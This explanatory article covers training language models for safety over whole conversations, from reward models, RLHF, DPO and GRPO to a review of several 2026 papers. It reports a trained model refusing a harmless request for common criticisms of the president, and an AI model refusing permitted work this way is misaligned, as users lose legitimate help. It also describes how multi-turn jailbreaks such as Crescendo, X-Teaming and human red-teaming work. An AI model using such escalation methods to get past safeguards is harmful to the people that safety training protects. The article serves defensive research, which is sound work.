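# Training language models for safety with rewards and preferences over whole conversations

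## How safety training scores replies, and what a conversation adds

Developers use safety training to teach a language model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Usually, the model writes a reply, a person or another model rates it, and an algorithm makes highly rated replies more likely. The standard methods rate one reply at a time, but someone with a harmful goal can spread it over several messages, none of which looks alarming by itself. Newer methods therefore score or compare whole conversations.

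A conversation consists of turns, each made up of one user message and the model's reply. The history of a reply is everything said before it, including the latest user message. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule for choosing replies, which assigns a probability to every possible reply given the history.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

Most of these methods start from comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people can often say which of two replies is better more easily than they can write an ideal reply. The basic unit of data is therefore the preference pair, two replies to the same prompt with one marked as better.

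A reward model turns many such pairs into a scoring function. It is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests, links these numbers to people's choices. The probability that a person prefers reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

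Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a reply that leads by 2 has a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score is meaningful only when compared with another from the same reward model.

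### RLHF, DPO and GRPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the policy. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on good example replies. They keep a frozen copy of the result, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and then train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

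The first term is the average score of the policy's own replies. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. It uses the KL divergence, which averages, over replies written by the trained policy, the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's probability under that policy to its probability under the reference policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities and grows as they become more different.

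Without the penalty, the policy can start producing replies unlike any that the reward model learned from, and high scores for such replies are weak evidence of quality. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a statistical mismatch, because the reward model is fitted to the initial policy's replies and training then changes the replies the policy produces. Developers differ on how strong the penalty should be. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early account of safety training at the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a weight of 0.001 and suspected that they might not have needed the penalty at all.

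Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact about the RLHF objective, which is that its best possible policy has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference policy's probabilities and tilts them towards high scores. Solving for the reward gives

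$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every reply the model could possibly write, which is far too expensive to compute. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and since both replies answer the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. Let $d(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ measure how much more probable the policy in training makes a reply than the reference policy does. What remains is then a loss that contains nothing but the two policies' probabilities:

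$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w)-d(y_l)\,]\big)\Big].$$

Each training step makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the policy currently ranks the two in the wrong order. The pairs normally exist before training begins, so the policy doesn't have to generate replies during training. The cancellation depends on both replies sharing the same prompt, so DPO over several turns needs its own derivation.

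Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, stays with reinforcement learning but simplifies it. The older algorithm for RLHF, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second large network to estimate how much reward to expect, so that it can tell a good outcome from an ordinary one. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ replies to the same prompt, scores them all, and compares each score with the group's average:

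$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose four replies get the scores 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each of the three good replies has an advantage of about +0.58 and the bad one about −1.73. Training then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) of the good replies more likely and every token of the bad reply less likely, with a cap on how far one step can go. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy remains as a separate term in the loss. Because a reply's advantage is measured only against the other replies in its group, GRPO usually needs many more samples per prompt than PPO does, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If all the replies in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the scores contribute nothing to the update,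 which matters for safety data.

### A conversation as a decision process

In all of these formulas a prompt arrives, the model replies, and the episode is over. Reinforcement learning has a standard way to describe longer episodes, the Markov decision process, in which an agent in some state takes an action and thereby reaches a next state. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, write a conversation in this form. The state is the history, the action is the model's reply, and the user supplies the next state by answering. With $u_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$, $h_t$ for the history up to and including that message, and $a_t$ for the model's reply,

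$$h_1=u_1,\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t),\qquad u_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid h_t,a_t),\qquad h_{t+1}=(h_t,a_t,u_{t+1}).$$

Here $P$ stands for the user's behaviour, which the model influences but does not control. The whole sequence of $T$ turns is a trajectory. Ordinary RLHF is the special case $T=1$.

Longer episodes change what makes a reply good, because a reply now also affects what the user says next. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well and can either answer anyway or ask the user for details. A rater who sees only those two replies will struggle to choose between them, since the value of the question depends on how the user responds and what the chatbot does with the response. Reinforcement learning expresses the value of a reply as $Q(h_t,a_t)$,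 the reward to expect at the end of the conversation if the model gives reply $a_t$ now and carries on in its usual way.

Researchers can estimate this value, which isn't visible in the text of the reply, by giving the model the history and the reply, letting it finish the conversation, and scoring the result. The generated continuation is called a rollout. A language model needs only the same partial transcript to restart from an earlier point, which a robot can't easily do, so researchers can generate as many alternative continuations from that point as they can pay for. They still need someone to play the user. A single score at the end also doesn't show how much each turn contributed to it, a problem known in reinforcement learning as credit assignment.

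### Gradual escalation

Safety training on whole conversations is meant to address gradual escalation, in which a user moves by small steps from harmless requests to a harmful one. In a harmless example, a bookshop's assistant has one rule, which is never to give away the ending of a certain novel. In turn 1 the user asks who wrote the book, in turn 2 who the main characters are, in turn 3 which of them appear in the last chapter, and in turn 4 what mood they are in by then. In turn 5 the user asks the assistant to combine its last three answers into one short paragraph and fill in whatever is missing, which would give away the ending.

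The fifth message mentions neither the novel nor its ending. Without the history, it is a routine editing request, and a judge (a model or classifier that labels replies or conversations as safe or unsafe) would have no reason to object. The damage also depends on the assistant's replies in turns 3 and 4, each of which might have passed as acceptable at the time. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) named this pattern Crescendo and studied it as an attack that starts from an innocuous topic and uses the model's own outputs to steer it further. It is also unclear where the assistant should have stopped. It should clearly refuse by turn 5, and a cautious designer might prefer a refusal at turn 4, but refusing at turn 2 would make the assistant useless to ordinary customers.

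### Three things that "multi-turn" can mean

Papers use "multi-turn training" for arrangements that differ a good deal in what they score.

| Arrangement | What one score covers | In the novel example |
|---|---|---|
| One reply after a multi-turn history | A single reply; earlier turns serve only as input | A rater compares two possible replies to the fifth message |
| Turn-level reward | Each reply separately | Five replies get five scores |
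| Conversation-level reward | The whole conversation, or its end state with the full history in view | One score records whether the ending came out |

RLHF for chat models has trained on replies that follow a multi-turn history from the start. Bai and colleagues collected their 2022 helpful-and-harmless data by asking paid workers to chat with a model and choose between two replies at every turn, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. The two replies in each comparison follow exactly the same history, so they form a shared-history pair. The reward model received the full conversation but learned to evaluate only the final reply, and the policy learned to write one reply to each recorded history.

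The policy that Bai and colleagues trained wrote only one reply per prompt, according to their appendix, although they describe a full conversation as one trajectory with a single reward at the end, which sounds like conversation-level scoring. They leave training over several steps to future work because it would require a second model to play the human. Scoring one reply at a time remains common. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *MUSIC* that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs and of longer conversations that differ only in the last turn. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) also takes the dialogue so far as context and scores only the last response.

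A turn-level reward gives feedback throughout the conversation, but it requires a rule for combining the scores. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) scores every turn for safety and helpfulness and takes a weighted sum. It gives more weight to turns where the safety score varies a lot between rollouts, treating that variation as a sign that the model's behaviour is unstable. But a score given at one turn can't take account of what follows. In the novel example, the reply to turn 3 looks fine when a judge scores it at turn 3. Shani and colleagues argue that judging intermediate replies this way can introduce serious bias, because later replies can change how good an earlier one was.

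A conversation-level reward scores a conversation only once it is complete. Shani and colleagues compare two complete conversations and judge only which is better. *MUSIC* similarly applies the Bradley-Terry formula to whole conversations $C$ instead of replies, so the probability of preferring $C_w$ to $C_l$ is $\sigma(r(C_w)-r(C_l))$. The two conversations need to share only their opening, and the better one may be better in several places. Credit assignment is harder, however, because one number has to guide the model's behaviour in every turn.

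What a score covers and which replies the training changes are separate choices, and some methods combine a conversation-level score with an update to a single reply. In *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model under training writes its replies throughout the conversation. In one version of the method, a judge then labels the last reply after reading the full conversation, which makes the score conversation-level as the table defines it. But the update trains the model only on the last reply and treats everything before it as context. The bookshop assistant would learn to refuse at turn 5 and would get no direct training on turns 3 and 4.

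### Who wrote the history

A model's input during a conversation includes its own earlier replies. In a training dataset, the earlier replies come from another model, an older version of the same model, or a person. The histories a model trains on therefore differ from the histories it is given in use, even if users behave identically in both.

Suppose every training history for the bookshop assistant comes from a careful model that changed the subject at turn 3. The new assistant learns to write excellent fifth replies after such histories. In use, however, it is slightly more talkative than the careful model, and by turn 5 its history already contains most of the last chapter, a situation that training never covered. The mismatch also grows, because models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, so one talkative reply makes later ones more likely.

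Gao and colleagues call this covariate shift, the statistical term for a difference in the distribution of inputs between training and use. The problem was already known in imitation learning, where a system that has copied only an expert's good runs has not learned to recover from its own mistakes. Two studies outside safety describe the same mechanism in language-model agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) attributes the problem to training on expert trajectories that miss the states the trained agent reaches on its own. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports that the gap between the agent's histories and the expert's widens over most of the task. In the safety literature, *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) describes a "static-to-dynamic generalization gap" between what a model learns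 from single-turn data and what it does as context accumulates.

A theorem from Shani and colleagues makes the accumulation exact. Take two policies that talk to the same kind of user. The KL divergence between the conversations they produce equals the sum of the divergences between their replies, turn by turn, averaged over the histories that the first policy reaches:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{conversations})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\right].$$

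A trained model that departs from its reference policy by an average of 0.1 per turn has departed by 1.0 over ten turns, so a penalty that looks tight for one reply can leave much more room over a conversation. The formula measures distance, not harm, so the drift could also be in a safe direction. Single-reply RLHF also computes the penalty on the training histories, so it does not directly restrain the model on the histories it creates itself. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) proves that, without extra assumptions, a low loss on single replies puts no useful limit on the risk of a whole conversation.

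The direct remedy is to have the model generate its own conversation histories during training and to regenerate them as it changes. This removes the mismatch only on the model's side, because the simulated user in those conversations may still behave differently from the people who later try to get unsafe replies from the model.

### Attack success rate, safe rate and over-refusal

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that end in a harmful reply, so a lower rate is safer. For conversations, the definition depends on what counts as an attempt. In *SoK*, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful if a judge's score reaches a set threshold at any turn within a fixed budget of turns. A larger budget or a lower threshold can therefore raise the ASR of an unchanged model.

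Who sends the messages matters just as much. In static replay, the user turns are fixed in advance and do not react to the model, while an adaptive attacker, human or machine, chooses each message based on the previous reply. The survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Single-Turn*, makes the same distinction between static and interactive evaluation in general. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats an ASR as an estimate of an underlying quantity and holds that two ASRs can be compared only if their underlying quantities are meaningfully comparable and each test validly measures its own. By that standard, an ASR from static replay and one from an adaptive attacker should not be ranked together without further argument.

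The safe rate is the percentage of test conversations in which a judge labels the scored reply safe. It equals 100% minus the ASR if both measures use the same attacks, the same judge and the same single reply, but often they don't. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply in turn 3 and refuses in turn 5, the last turn. The conversation is a successful attack under an ASR that counts harm at any turn, but safe under a safe rate based on the last reply.

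Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Researchers measure it as the share of a separate set of harmless requests that the model refuses, so lower is better. The other two measures can't detect it. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero and a safe rate of 100%, but as the bookshop's assistant it would refuse even to say who wrote a book.

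## Deciding whether whole conversations are needed

A developer who wants a model to withstand gradual escalation first has to decide whether to train it on whole conversations or to use the usual preference pairs on single requests more effectively. Whole conversations are harder to produce because someone has to play the user. Li and colleagues (October 2026) supply arguments for both choices. They prove that a low loss on single replies puts no useful limit on the risk of a conversation, yet they train on single requests and cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by nearly half.

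### Why a low loss on single requests guarantees little

Li and colleagues measure danger by trajectory risk, the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation of $T$ turns. A training set holds a finite number of prompts, so an attacker can open with a message longer than any of them. Every later history contains that message, so none of them appears in the training set. Suppose two policies answer all the training prompts identically, but on every other history one always replies safely and the other always replies unsafely. They have the same preference loss, but against this attacker their trajectory risks are $0$ and $T$, the lowest and highest possible values.

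Small risks also add up over a conversation. Suppose that at every turn, if nothing has gone wrong so far, the chance of an unsafe reply is at least $p$. The chance of at least one unsafe reply in $T$ turns is then at least

$$1-(1-p)^T.$$

With $p=0.02$ and $T=20$, this comes to $1-0.98^{20}\approx 0.33$. A model that replies safely on 98% of turns fails in about a third of such conversations.

The same proposition covers a weakness within a single reply. A preference loss compares complete replies, so it can fall just because the model has become unlikely to begin the harmful one. If the conversation gets the model past the first word of the harmful reply, the second word may be as likely as it was before training.

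These results give a developer good reason to distrust the training loss, but they are a weaker argument for training on conversations. The proof works for any finite training set, including a set of conversations, because an attacker can open with a message longer than any in the set. The formula for accumulated risk also applies to every model, regardless of how it was trained. If better training on single requests cut $p$ from 0.02 to 0.002, the minimum risk over 20 turns would drop from 33% to about 4%. The case for conversation data therefore depends on whether it makes a model safer on the conversation histories that arise in attacks than equally good training on single requests does, which only experiments can show.

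### When safety on single requests carries over

The opposing argument is that many different conversations lead to similar harmful answers. A customer can approach the ending of the bookshop's novel through its characters, its mood or its last chapter, but each attempt succeeds only if the assistant writes out the ending. If training has made the assistant very unlikely to do so when asked directly, it may also be unlikely to do so at turn 5.

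Li and colleagues work out the conditions for this, one token at a time. At each point in a reply, some possible next tokens would be unsafe, and the model gives them some total probability, called the unsafe probability below. Their bound on the trained model's trajectory risk is

$$\text{risk}\;\le\;\big[\,1-\rho\,(1-e^{\,2\varepsilon-\Delta})\,\big]\,B+L.$$

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
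|---|---|---|
| Risk budget $B$ | The original model's unsafe probability, added up over the conversations that the trained model has under attack | Left open |
| Covered share $\rho$ | The part of the budget at points that match a training request with the same harmful aim, where training achieved the suppression below | 0.8 |
| Suppression $\Delta$ | At those training requests, training cut the unsafe probability to at most $e^{-\Delta}$ of its original value | 3, a cut to about 5% |
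| Transfer slack $\varepsilon$ | An allowance for differences between a conversation and its matching request: a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ for the trained model and another for the original | 0.5, a factor of about 1.65 each time |
| Leakage $L$ | Any increase in unsafe probability at points outside the covered share | 0 |

At a covered point in a conversation, the trained model's unsafe probability is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its unsafe probability at the matching request. Training has multiplied the probability at that request by $e^{-\Delta}$. Before training, the probability at the request was at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the original model's unsafe probability at the point in the conversation. Multiplying the three factors gives $e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta}$.

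In the example this is $e^{1-3}\approx 0.135$, so the covered part of the budget shrinks from 80% to about 11%. The uncovered 20% is unchanged, which leaves about 31% of the original budget. Stronger suppression could not bring the total below 20%, because it does not affect uncovered points. If slack rose from 0.5 to 1.5, it would cancel the suppression entirely and the bound would show no improvement.

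This doesn't show that risk fell by 69%, because the budget describes how the original model would behave on the trained model's histories, and the original model's own conversations may develop differently. Suppose the original bookshop assistant averages 0.5 unsafe replies per conversation under attack, but the trained assistant's conversations run into situations the original would have handled badly, so that the budget there is 2. Then the bound is 31% of 2, or 0.62, which is above 0.5, so it can't rule out that training made the assistant less safe. The budget also adds up probabilities over many tokens, so it can exceed the number of turns, in which case the bound may not usefully limit the attack success rate.

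Li and colleagues did not estimate the covered share, the slack or the leakage for any model. The theorem therefore explains how safety could carry over from single requests, but the evidence that it does comes from their experiments.

### Weighting the refusal and erasing the harmful reply

Li and colleagues train on 400 harmful requests, each with a safe reply and a rejected one. The safe replies are mostly short refusals, with a median length of 14 words. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, their method does not give every word of a refusal equal weight.

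It compares two frozen models. One is the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The other, $\pi_{\text{abl}}$, is a publicly available copy from which someone has removed the internal direction that produces refusals. For token $j$ of a safe reply, the difference

$$r_j=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid\cdot)-\log\pi_{\text{abl}}(y_j\mid\cdot)$$

is large when the token depends on the model's ability to refuse. Earlier methods weight each token by its own score of this kind. Li and colleagues add a discounted share of the scores that follow:

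$$G_j=r_j+\lambda\,G_{j+1},\qquad \lambda=0.5.$$

Suppose a refusal begins "I cannot", with scores of 0.6 for "I", 1.0 for "cannot" and zero for everything after them. Then $G$ is $0.6+0.5\times1.0=1.1$ for "I" and 1.0 for "cannot", so "I" gets the greater weight despite its lower score, because it leads into the refusal. The method rescales these values within each reply and trains the model to make the heavily weighted tokens more likely. The paper calls this weighting "trajectory-aware", but the trajectory is the sequence of tokens in one reply, and no training example contains a second turn.

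The method treats rejected replies differently, using a step called erasure. Lowering the probability of a whole harmful reply also penalizes its harmless words and can leave close substitutes for the harmful ones untouched, so erasure selects up to ten positions where the model in training favours the rejected token most strongly compared with the original model. At each position, it trains against a mixture of that token and the model's ten most likely alternatives. Some of those alternatives may be harmless, and the loss doesn't guarantee that every harmful one becomes less likely.

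A third component protects the model's general abilities. Developers usually do this by mixing in harmless examples. Li and colleagues instead penalize the size of the safety loss's gradient, which discourages large changes to the model and needs no extra data.

### Results on five models

Li and colleagues trained five open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and tested them against seven multi-turn attacks. Two used static replay, and in the other five a separate language model acted as an adaptive attacker. An attack counted as successful if a judge found a harmful reply at any turn.

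Their method had the lowest ASR in all 35 combinations of model and attack. They also report in their introduction that mean ASR fell from 52.81% for unnamed "previous methods" to 28.98%. In the result tables, 52.81% is the average for W-DOOR, an earlier single-request method from Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*. W-DOOR also weights the tokens of a refusal and lowers the probability of harmful replies, but it weights each token by its own score. The table gives the mean ASR over the seven attacks, in percent.

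| Model | Before training | W-DOOR | Best competing method | Li and colleagues (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.26 | 53.13 | 53.13 | 26.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.87 | 59.28 | 58.91 | 27.14 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.45 | 49.90 | 49.90 | 27.31 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 59.87 | 42.76 | 42.76 | 29.49 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.14 | 58.99 | 54.68 | 34.43 |
| Mean | 57.12 | 52.81 | 51.88 | 28.98 |

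The figures for the two largest models may be unreliable. All seven results for the untrained Qwen-3.5-27B are identical to those for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, and six of the seven W-DOOR results for Qwen-3.6-27B are identical to W-DOOR's results for Llama. Both look like copying errors. W-DOOR also ran in a reduced form on these two models, with equal weights for all tokens and no harmless examples. But the conclusion holds without these two models, since W-DOOR averages 54.10% on the three smaller ones and the new method averages 27.00%.

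The competing methods show how little ordinary training on single requests can achieve. Five of the seven raised the mean attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3.1-8B, and all seven raised it on Qwen-3.6-27B.

Li and colleagues removed the components one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the token weighting raised the mean attack success rate (ASR) from 27.14% to 50.37%, while removing erasure raised it only to 34.91%. Adding the weighting to plain DPO lowered DPO's ASR from 58.91% to 41.25%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the weighting. Removing the gradient penalty lowered ASR to 20.89%, but it also lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, by almost three points.

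The gain also depends on the settings. Mean ASR is 43.55% if only each token's own score counts ($\lambda=0$) and 40.26% if later scores count for much more ($\lambda=0.9$). Training against 20 positions and alternatives instead of ten gives 46.60%. Li and colleagues compared these settings on the same attacks they report as results, which makes the Llama figures look too good. But Gemma-3-1B and Qwen-3.5-9B did about as well with similar settings, so choosing the settings this way probably explains only a small part of the improvement.

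More than a quarter of attacks still succeed. The hardest to defend against is X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and revise the conversation together. It succeeded 53.96% of the time on average and 76.73% against Qwen-3.5-9B.

Over-refusal also increased: the Llama model refused 17.23% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a standard over-refusal test, up from 5.48%. With a weaker gradient penalty, it refused 12.15%, close to W-DOOR's 11.75%, and its mean ASR was 31.32%, compared with W-DOOR's 59.28%. This is the fairest comparison in the paper because the two models refuse harmless prompts about equally often, and the advantage in ASR is still large. However, XSTest uses single prompts, so it can't detect a model that has become too cautious late in a harmless conversation. One published transcript suggests that this happens. After a general discussion of political leaders, the user asks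 for the most common criticisms of the current president. The model refuses, saying that such criticism is illegal or harmful, and the judge records this as a defeated attack.

### Whether multi-turn attacks are only repeated attempts

Training on single requests would look even more promising if multi-turn attacks were less distinctive, as *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler than They Seem* (Yang et al., 2025) argues. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model past its safety training. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the finding, an attacker can recover much of the advantage of a multi-turn jailbreak by varying a single-turn one. On this view, a conversation helps the attacker largely because it offers more attempts, and a developer should concentrate on making each attempt less likely to succeed.

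Independent evidence supports this for some attacks. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks under a budget of up to 50 exchanges and a strict budget of at most 10 with no fresh starts. The strict budget lowered the attack success rate of three attacks by 12 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model under attack. The success rate of Crescendo, the gradual-escalation attack, never changed by more than about five points. Repeated attempts thus explain a good deal of the success of some automated attacks, but much less of the success of gradual escalation. The strict budget still allows a ten-turn conversation, so this experiment doesn't test whether a single message would work as well.

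How much a conversation adds over a single message depends on how good the single-turn attack is. *M2S* (2025) condensed successful multi-turn attacks into single prompts, which often did as well as the original conversations or better. *MultiBreak* (2026) tested the same harmful goals in both formats and found that conversations exposed more failures than single adversarial prompts. The two results are compatible because *MultiBreak* took its single prompts from a separate generator rather than from multi-turn attacks.

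The usual training data may not be enough, even if Yang and colleagues are right about attackers. A prompt that packs an escalation into one message looks very different from the short, direct requests in most safety datasets. A model trained only on those requests may fail on both the condensed prompt and the conversation.

Earlier single-request methods often failed in this way. Zhao and colleagues tested W-DOOR on Llama-3-8B and found that it reduced ASR from 54.7% to 3.4% against attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue, but only from 52.1% to 44.7% against gradual escalation. They suggest that the lack of multi-turn training data may be the reason. However, a model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal states behind harmful output, had an ASR of 21.3% in the same escalation test, even though that defence was also designed for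 single-turn attacks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) cites evidence that multi-turn attacks written by people still get past circuit breakers. A good result against one kind of conversation is therefore weak evidence about another.

### Training on conversations in a direct comparison

Li and colleagues trained all the methods they compared on the same 400 single requests, including X-Boundary, which normally uses multi-turn examples. The experiment shows that one way of using single requests is much better than seven others, but it doesn't show whether training on conversations would have been better still.

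*SaFeR-Steer* comes closer to answering that. It trains the same small vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, on either single-turn or multi-turn data. The results below are the percentage of test conversations with an average safety score of at least 2.8 on a scale from −3 to 3. Before training, the result was 12.55%.

| Training | Single-turn data | Multi-turn data |
|---|---|---|
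| Fine-tuning on example replies | 21.77 | 41.61 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 17.14 | 55.54 |

Training on conversations produced clearly better multi-turn safety than training on single requests at both stages. Reinforcement learning widened the gap because it lowered multi-turn safety in the model trained on single requests and raised it in the model trained on conversations. The model trained on conversations also kept its safety on single requests, where the full method scored 81.84%, compared with 73.53% for the best of six existing single-turn methods.

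This is the strongest evidence for training on whole conversations, but it has limits. The same process generated the training and test conversations, which favours a model that has seen the format. If the two training sets held similar numbers of examples, the multi-turn set also contained about six times as many replies. The single-turn training used ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO, without anything like the token weighting that was decisive in Li and colleagues' results.

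*SaFeR-Steer* also reports that models trained on single requests score much lower when tested on whole conversations, with one falling from 73.20% to 26.94%. This drop doesn't prove that the history weakens each refusal, because a conversation passes only if nearly every reply in it is rated fully safe. If a model had an independent 73.2% chance of a fully safe reply at each turn, it would give six in a row only about 15% of the time. The comparison in the table avoids this problem because all the models in it were tested on the same conversations.

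Training on conversation data can also weaken other abilities. *TurnWise* (2026), which studied general chat ability rather than safety, found that fine-tuning on synthetic conversations lowered scores on single-turn tests of instruction-following and knowledge. Preference training on conversations left single-turn chat ability mostly unaffected. Developers who use conversations therefore have some reason to use them as preference data, or at least to check the quality of the generated replies before fine-tuning on them.

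Researchers could settle the dispute by training one text model with the objective of Li and colleagues on single requests and another with the same objective on conversations containing the same number of replies, then testing both against attackers that neither model faced in training. Until someone runs that experiment, a developer can run a smaller check on their own model. After the best available training on single requests, they can pursue the same harmful goals first with repeated and varied single requests and then through gradual escalation, allowing the same number of messages each time. If the two success rates are close, better single-request training is the cheaper next step. If escalation succeeds much more often, the model is failing on histories that its training data doesn't contain, and the developer has good reason to pay for conversations.

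## Building the conversations and the preference pairs

Training on conversations requires some in which the user is working towards a harmful goal and some harmless ones, so that the model also learns when to keep answering. A person or program then has to judge which replies or conversations are better. Public datasets differ in who played the user, which matters because a model can do well against the kind of user it trained on and badly against another.

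### Sources of harmful-goal conversations

Skilled people are the most effective source of attack conversations. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, employed experienced red-teamers, people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses. Each had up to 30 minutes to get a harmful answer from a defended model, and a human reviewer and a classifier checked the successes. Against one defence, the red-teamers had an attack success rate (ASR) of 70.4%, compared with 0% for automated attacks in its developers' own tests. The 537 successful conversations make up the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) dataset.

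Such conversations take a long time to produce. A successful attempt took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, so the 537 successes alone took more than 100 hours. The red-teamers were also a fairly uniform group, all native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees. MHJ contains no ready-made preference pairs, because Li, Han and colleagues removed the models' replies along with other sensitive material before releasing it. A developer can have their own model answer the recorded messages, but as in any static replay, a later message may refer to something the new model never said.

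Scripted generators, in which a general-purpose language model plays the user by following a written procedure, are much cheaper. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) used an automated attack called ActorAttack to turn 600 harmful requests into SafeMTData, a set of 1,680 conversations. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used the multi-agent attack of the same name to produce XGuard-Train, a set of 30,000 conversations based on 10,000 harmful requests. Conversations in each set average about five turns.

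The main weakness of a generator is repetition. Ren and colleagues scored how much the messages varied when an attack ran several times, and their own generator, ActorAttack, got 0.32 to 0.36, compared with 0.22 to 0.25 for Crescendo. Rahman and colleagues later scored ActorAttack's plans at 0.28 and their own at 0.70. Both teams used distances between embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. These scores can rise when the generator changes only the user's job or the setting, even if the conversations still work in the same way.

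A third option is to train a model to do the probing. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to attack over several turns, then trained it in alternation with the target model. Over three rounds, the prober's average success rate against six models rose from 58.1% to 63.9%. Because the two models generate new conversations in every round, the histories contain the target's current replies, which reduces the mismatch between training and use. But the prober learns only what its reward favours. In *MTSA*, the reward combined a safety classifier's verdict with a bonus for variety, so the prober gained nothing from harms that the classifier missed. Its initial training examples also covered only four broad styles of attack.

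Whatever the source of the conversations, keeping only successful attacks affects what a model can learn from them. MHJ contains only attacks that worked. The STEER datasets, which *SaFeR-Steer* introduced, include their strongest attacks only if these succeeded against one fixed model. This selection concentrates training on real weaknesses, but they are the weaknesses of the model that was attacked. A model that would have refused at turn 2 learns less from a history in which a different model complied until turn 4.

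### Harmless conversations that look the same

Suppose every harmful conversation in the bookshop assistant's training set has five turns and every harmless one has a single turn. The assistant can handle them all correctly by refusing any request in the fifth turn, even a question about opening hours. Now suppose the harmless conversations also have five turns but are all about delivery and gift wrapping. The assistant can then handle them all correctly by refusing any late question about the novel. In each case, the shortcut fits the data as well as the intended rule does, so a low training loss doesn't show which one the assistant has learned.

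Models pick up rules like these. *Defensive M2S* (2026) notes that XSTest, a test for over-refusal, showed that models refuse safe prompts because the wording resembles that of harmful ones. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes over-refusal to harmless prompts framed like jailbreaks, for example as role-play or a hypothetical.

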